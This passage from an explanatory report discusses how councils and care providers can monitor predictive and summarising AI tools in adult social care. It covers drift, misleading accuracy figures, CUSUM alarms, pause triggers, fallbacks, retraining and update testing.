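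| nH Predict | News reports and a lawsuit by patients' families | No decision to stop it in the February 2025 ruling | None to measure | None ordered | Two contract claims allowed to proceed; allegations not decided in that ruling |
| Australia, job seekers' payments | A legal warning | The government | Almost 10 months from warning to pause | No automated cancellations during the pause | A finding by the Ombudsman that cancellations were unlawful |

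## Detecting worse outcomes and stopping or changing a system

Australian officials had a legal warning to act on when their automated system was unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments, but a council will seldom be warned that its falls prediction tool has become less accurate. Its managers have to notice the change in their own figures, which become harder to interpret once staff act on the tool's predictions. They then have to decide whether to stop the tool, change it or keep using it while they investigate.

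### Which figures to watch

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists many things to monitor, including error rates, missing data and the number of alerts. The table adapts this list for adult social care and adds complaints and reviews.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | People who came to harm without a flag | Nobody may record a fall that nobody saw |
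| False alarms | Visits to people who were safe | A fall that a visit prevented looks like a false alarm |
| Calibration: whether about 10 in 100 people with a 10% score do fall | Scores that are too high or too low | Visits reduce the number who fall |
| Results by group | More misses among men than women, for example | Small groups have few cases |
| Complaints | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Many people never complain |
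| Successful reviews | Wrong results that reviewers could correct | Reviewers who must follow a faulty rule will uphold its results |
| Serious harm | The outcomes that matter most | Harm is rare and has many causes |

Care awards have no later outcome to check, so managers depend on complaints, reviews and independent reassessments of a sample.

Managers can also check the data going into a tool, which usually reveals a problem sooner. If half the bed sensors stop sending readings, someone can see it the same day, while any extra falls may take months to become obvious. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for a fall in performance. This makes sense because either can happen without the other. The paper cites a review in which only 9%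 of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after launch.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to monitor for it. A small home-care company is unlikely to be better prepared than a hospital.

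Drift, a loss of performance over time, is common enough to justify checking for it. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software for examining tissue samples, cites research that found some drift in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. According to the review, this is not the share of tools that will deteriorate in use.

### When a prevented fall looks like a false alarm

Hospitals use software to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff may follow up those at high risk after they go home. If the follow-up works, the patients stay well and the prediction appears to have been wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts this with a loan applicant whom a model rates as risky. The lender charges more interest, which may cause the default the model predicted. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) says that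 standard accuracy measures are biased unless analysts account for who received the follow-up.

In the earlier example of 1,000 clients, the tool flagged 215 people, 80 of whom would fall without a visit. It missed another 20 who would fall. Suppose visits prevent a quarter of the 80 falls. Total falls drop from 100 to 80, but the share of flagged people who fall drops from 37% to 28%. The tool also appears to catch 75% of falls instead of 80%. A manager who looked only at accuracy might withdraw a tool that had helped to prevent 20 falls.

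A tool can also do harm while its accuracy seems to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. It stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because their predicted survival is shorter. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients die sooner than they would have with treatment. Their earlier deaths mean that the model separates patients who live longer from those who die sooner even more clearly than before.

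The same could happen with reablement, short-term help to regain skills such as washing and cooking. Suppose a council has offered it to all 200 people leaving hospital, and then limits it to those with a predicted chance above 50% of still living at home in six months.

| | Offered to everyone | Offered only above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 less frail people: still at home | 80 | 80 |
| 100 frailer people: still at home | 45 | 25 |
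| AUC of the tool | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination, or how well a tool separates people who have an outcome from people who do not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who stayed at home had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the AUC rises because 20 frailer people have lost their homes.

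Checking calibration would have revealed a change in this case, since the tool predicted that 45 frailer people would stay at home and only 25 did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that good calibration does not show that a tool is beneficial either. If a tool is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it, either nobody's treatment has changed or it has changed only for people whom the treatment does not affect. A falls tool that leads to useful visits should therefore overestimate how many flagged people fall.

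Better predictive discrimination can be a good or bad sign, depending on who received help before the tool was introduced and who receives it now. This table restates the result for care services.

| Before the tool | With the tool | If discrimination improves | If discrimination worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody got the help | People at high risk of harm get it | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everyone got the help | People at high risk of harm get it | Beneficial | Harmful |
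| Nobody got the help | People likely to do well get it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone got the help | People likely to do well get it | Harmful | Beneficial |

The mathematics assumes that the organisation previously treated everyone alike, the tool uses a single yes-or-no fact, and the mix of people has not changed. Few councils meet these conditions, because social workers were already choosing whom to visit. The table is therefore a warning about accuracy figures, but a council could not use it to judge its own tool.

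van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking people's outcomes and changes in who receives treatment. A comparison of outcomes before and after launch can still mislead if staffing or the weather changed at the same time. They consider a cluster randomised trial the best test, in which some groups of care staff have the tool and others do not. A home-care company could do this by introducing the tool at a random half of its branches first.

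### Watching the clients who got no visit

If visits distort the figures, analysts can look only at people who did not get a visit. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works. Analysts should compare people with similar scores, because those without a visit mostly have low scores. If 10% of unvisited people with a 10% score used to fall and 15% do now, the tool has probably drifted.

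This comparison is valid if staff choose whom to visit using only the score and other recorded facts. It can also work if staff use unrecorded facts, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time. It may fail if staff begin to distrust the tool and rely more on their own impressions, because that also changes which people go unvisited.

Feng and colleagues also simulated staff who trusted a tool too much and treated nearly everyone with a risk above 50%. This overreliance greatly delayed detection when the model deteriorated most for high-risk people, because almost nobody at high risk remained untreated. They mention randomly withholding recommendations for some patients, where that is ethical. A council that cannot visit every flagged client could choose at random whom to visit among those with similar risk, and learn from what happens to those who have to wait.

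### From 20 injurious falls a month to 26

Drift can also be too small to notice in any one month. Suppose a service with 1,000 clients expects 20 falls causing injury each month, and the true average rises to 26. If falls happen independently, chance alone gives monthly totals a standard deviation of about 4.5 when the average is 20 (the square root of 20). A common rule is to raise an alarm when a month's total is more than three standard deviations above the expected figure, which here means 34 or more.

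After the rise, each month has only a 7.5% chance of reaching 34 injuries, so the alarm takes an average of about 13 months to go off. By then, about 80 more people have been injured than the service expected.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from month to month. If S is the running total and X is this month's number of falls, the rule is:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + X − 23)

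The 23 is halfway between 20 and 26. When the average is 20, the total keeps returning to zero, and when it is 26, the total grows by about three a month. In this invented example, the service investigates when the total reaches 10 and considers a pause when it reaches 20.

| Month after the rise | Injurious falls | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 11: investigate |
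| 5 | 28 | 16 |
| 6 | 24 | 17 |
| 7 | 27 | 21: consider a pause |

No month comes close to 34. On average, the running total takes about four months to reach 10 and seven to reach 20. Without any real rise, it would reach 10 by chance about once every five years, which is acceptable if the only consequence is an investigation. It would reach 20 by chance much less often than a single month would reach 34.

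Real falls are less regular than the calculation assumes. One client may fall five times, and icy weather may injure several people in a week, so the chart would raise more false alarms than calculated. The service should adjust the expected number of falls for the season and the number of clients. An alarm also doesn't show the cause of the extra falls, which might be a staff shortage, a flu outbreak or frailer clients.

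Feng and colleagues developed a more elaborate CUSUM that monitors whether the scores still match the outcomes. They tested it on hospital data with a tool that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The version that nobody had updated triggered an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

### Why a 50-bed home has to pool its figures

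At the same rate, a home with 50 residents would average one injurious fall a month, rising to 1.3. The three-standard-deviation rule would raise an alarm only if there were five or more falls in a month. After the rise, the chance of this is about 1.1% a month, so detection would take about eight years on average. A cumulative chart set to give false alarms about as rarely would still take roughly four years, by which time the residents, the staff and the software could all have changed.

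Twenty such homes together have 1,000 residents, so their combined figures could show the rise as quickly as the larger service's did. The homes would need a shared definition of an injurious fall and a record of which software version each was using. A council or an independent body would be a better choice than the supplier to collect the figures, because the supplier has an interest in the result.

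Pooling data across homes helps detect a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad update, but it can hide a fault that affects only one. If a broken link to the care records doubled one home's falls from one a month to two, the total for all twenty homes would rise only from 20 to 21. Each home therefore still has to review each serious fall and check whether the tool had the right data.

### Triggers and the power to pause

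*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and stopping a system. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, proposes suspending a system when essential data is missing or performance goes outside preset limits. Setting the limits early matters because people who chose the tool may be tempted to explain away the figures after an alarm.

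Detecting some faults doesn't require statistics. For example, working out one case by hand could have proved the cerebral palsy error in Arkansas. The table is an untested illustration of how a council might combine these triggers.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor or record link fails | Staff review the affected clients without the tool | Duty manager |
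| Staff prove one miscalculation | Staff stop using the result for everyone in the same circumstances | Duty manager |
| The cumulative total reaches 10 | Analysts investigate while the tool stays on | Service manager |
| The cumulative total reaches 20 | The service pauses the tool unless there is good evidence of another cause | Director or deputy |
| Lawyers advise that the use is unlawful | The council pauses the unlawful use | Director or deputy |

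One person should be able to order a pause, including at weekends, because a brief pause usually does less damage than a serious fault left running. Restarting should need a second person who did not choose the tool. The Scottish oversight groups that McLaughlin and colleagues encourage could agree what should trigger a pause, but a group that meets monthly cannot act quickly enough to order one. The EU's AI Act will make it a legal duty to suspend high-risk systems that present a risk.

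A council could pause only part of a system. It could keep transcription and switch off summaries, or keep a funding calculation for most people while assessors set hours for those with a particular condition. It should first check that the same fault has not affected others in a less obvious way.

### Working without the software

Switching off a summarising tool gives social workers more writing to do. Suppose a council has 40 social workers who each write up five visits a week. The earlier estimates were 90 minutes per visit by hand and 25 minutes with a carefully checked draft. Without the tool, the team needs an extra 217 hours a week, equivalent to nearly six full-time workers. If the council has already cut those posts or filled the time with new cases, it has to hire temporary staff, delay some assessments or accept shorter records.

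Each kind of software needs its own fallback:

- For a falls tool, staff could visit people who have fallen in the past three months, using a list that someone prints every week in case the computers fail.
- For funding software, people could keep their existing hours while a practice lead approves temporary awards for new applicants.
- For a summarising tool, staff need a short form and enough recent practice at writing assessments to use it well.

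Returning to paper may be unrealistic once a digital system is in use. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, a report from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, describes a discussion on 11 February 2026 among regulators, clinicians and developers about managing changes to AI medical devices. It does not set out the agency's policy. Participants noted that staffing and working methods change around a digital system, so reverting to an earlier way of working may be very hard. They thought plans for emergencies and business continuity should cover major outages.

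The simulation workshop was a discussion, and nobody had to run a service without its software. None of the studies described here measured a real outage, a shutdown drill or a shadow run in adult social care. A council would therefore have to test its own fallback, perhaps by switching off the tool in one team for a day and counting delayed visits, unfinished records and calls for help.

### Telling people and reopening past decisions

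Stopping a faulty tool does not help people who already have a wrong result. If an update in March made summaries omit more needs, for example, the council has to find every summary produced since then. It can do this only if it stored the software version, the original draft and the worker's corrections with each record.

Suppose there are 3,000 such summaries. Staff check a random 100 against the recordings and find that eight leave out a need that could affect the person's care. The best estimate is 240 faulty summaries, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 to 450. This is enough to justify checking all 3,000, starting with people who live alone or whose care the council has cut or refused. If the council has deleted the recordings, staff have to ask people about their needs again. The council therefore has a reason to keep recordings until faults are less likely to be discovered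 late, though keeping them longer increases the risk to privacy.

The council should halt any cuts based on those summaries and tell the people who may be affected without waiting to check every case, because they cannot otherwise know that their award depends on a faulty summary. A useful notice would give the dates of the fault, explain what the summaries may have left out and say that nobody needs to appeal to get a review. Relatives or advocates may need the notice too.

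### Conditions for restarting

*High Time for Pathology AI* calls for the software to be checked again, where needed, before staff resume using it. For a care tool, the council should know what caused the fault and test the repair on ordinary cases as well as those that went wrong, because a repair for people with cerebral palsy might introduce an error for people with diabetes.

The tool could then run without showing its results to staff. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* calls this a silent trial and says its length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the tool predicts. A service with 20 injurious falls a month would need five months to observe 100. That is too long to leave a useful tool off if a simple coding repair has passed its tests, so a council might restart sooner and lower its alarm threshold for a while.

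Some tools should not go back into use after they are stopped. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will have a limited life because they deteriorate beyond repair or a better method replaces them.

### Correcting a model without hiding the problem

When a tool's scores have drifted, developers can start with a small correction. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review about kidney disease, recommends adjusting the model's intercept and slope first, and partly or fully retraining the model only if needed. Changing the intercept raises or lowers everyone's odds by the same factor, while changing the slope widens or narrows the gap between people with high and low scores. Neither helps if the model's input data are wrong, so the service has to investigate the cause of the drift before anyone retrains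 the model.

Retraining can introduce errors. Suppose a man has a 25% chance of falling, and regular visits reduce it to 15%. A model retrained on the new records predicts a 15% chance for people like him. This is below the 20% threshold for visits, so staff stop visiting and his chance returns to 25%. Developers can reduce this problem by including visits in the model and predicting each person's risk without them, but they need good records of who received a visit and why.

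Frequent retraining can also delay or prevent alarms. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations after a large change in risk. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model, which is a good result if the correction is real. Feng and colleagues advise keeping retraining data separate from monitoring data so that the check remains independent.

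### Testing a new version of a summarising tool

Several parts of a summarising tool can change: the language model, its instructions, the documents it can consult and its settings. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought switching to another version of the underlying model was riskier than making small changes to the instructions. Rickman's audit found wide differences between models, which supports their caution. A council should therefore record all these parts under one version number and store that number with every summary.

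It also needs a fixed set of test conversations. Experienced staff could prepare 100 invented visits and agree on ten facts that the summary of each one must include. They would run the old and new versions of the software on every conversation several times, because the output varies. They would then count omissions, inventions and misplaced emphasis. Some visits should be written in two versions that differ only in whether the person is a man or a woman.

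If the old version omits 50 of the 1,000 facts and the new one omits 70, the difference is barely large enough to suggest more than chance. Omissions in the same summary may also have a common cause, which would make the result even less certain. The council should count the most dangerous omissions separately, such as a risk of choking. Even if the new version includes all 100 such facts in a test, it could still omit up to about 3% of facts of this kind in general use.

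Another AI system could mark the summaries faster than staff, but workshop participants warned that it might miss the same things as the tool being tested. The test set also becomes less representative as the council's clients and services change. Replacing it would make old and new results impossible to compare, so the council could keep the original cases and report results for newer ones separately.

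If a council accepts any update that omits no more than one extra fact in 100 compared with the previous version, five updates could raise the omission rate from 5% to 10% without breaking the rule. Each new version should therefore also be nearly as good as the one the council first approved, or better. Participants in the MHRA workshop agreed that developers should track cumulative change but did not settle when it should trigger a new assessment.

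After these tests, the old and new versions can run side by side on real conversations, with the person's permission. Social workers see only the old version's draft, and a separate reviewer examines cases where the two drafts contain different facts. Agreement between the drafts is weak evidence of accuracy because both may omit the same thing, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of drafts against the recordings.

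The council can't do any of this if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. McLaughlin and colleagues advise organisations to find out how suppliers manage updates and how those updates affect performance. A contract could require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of a new model, except for urgent security repairs, and to keep the old version available during the test. The council also needs access to the old version if it has to return to it. A supplier that rents the language model from another company may be unable to promise this, in which case the council should treat switching off the summaries as its fallback.

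### How medical-device rules handle updates

Much care software, such as tools that calculate care hours, probably falls outside medical-device law, but McLaughlin and colleagues warn organisations to check whether a tool's functions could make it a device. The device rules are also a useful model for contracts, because regulators have had to decide which updates a developer can make without seeking approval again.

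In the United States, the FDA reviews a developer's predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will build and test them, and what effects they may have (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The developer can then make those changes without submitting a new application for each. Other changes may still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

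In Great Britain, developers must assess how significant each update is and consider whether to apply for approval again, according to the MHRA's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*. At the time of the February workshop, British law had no formal equivalent of the American plans, although the MHRA supported such plans and had agreed five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada. Draft regulations for 2026 would introduce formal plans, according to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*. In September 2026 an expert commission recommended continuous monitoring of health AI in real use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). The government had not yet responded.

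A council could copy the American approach by approving a list of permitted changes when it signs the contract. Correcting the spelling of local place names might need no further approval, while a new language model would need the full set of tests. Pre-approval shouldn't extend to a new purpose. If a supplier adds a risk rating to a transcription tool, the council should assess it as a different product, even if the name and price stay the same.

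van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's guiding principles of 2021 and 2023 because the monitoring in them seems to centre on predictive performance. An update that passes an accuracy test could still direct help away from people who would benefit, like the frailer people in the reablement example. Councils that borrow these rules should add a check on who receives help after the change.

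### The cost of stopping a useful tool too soon

Suppose the service with 1,000 clients has 20 injurious falls a month when the tool works properly, and would have 22 if staff chose whom to visit without it. The number has now risen to 26. If the tool is at fault, pausing it would reduce falls to 22 a month, preventing four. If something else is causing the rise, such as a flu outbreak, pausing the tool would increase falls to 28 a month, causing two more.

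If p is the probability that the tool is at fault, pausing is better when 4p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above one third. Managers who put p at 60% would allow an average of 1.6 extra falls for each month they delayed the pause. If the tool had never prevented any falls, any real suspicion of a fault would justify a pause. The service therefore needs to know before an alarm occurs how much the tool helps, which is another reason to test it at randomly chosen branches when it is introduced.

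Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. A council that tracks seven measures for each of five tools has 35 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm once in five years, the council will get about seven a year, and pausing a tool each time would disrupt services when nothing was wrong. The council should normally respond to an early alarm by starting an investigation with a deadline. If a miscalculation is proven, it should stop the affected use immediately.
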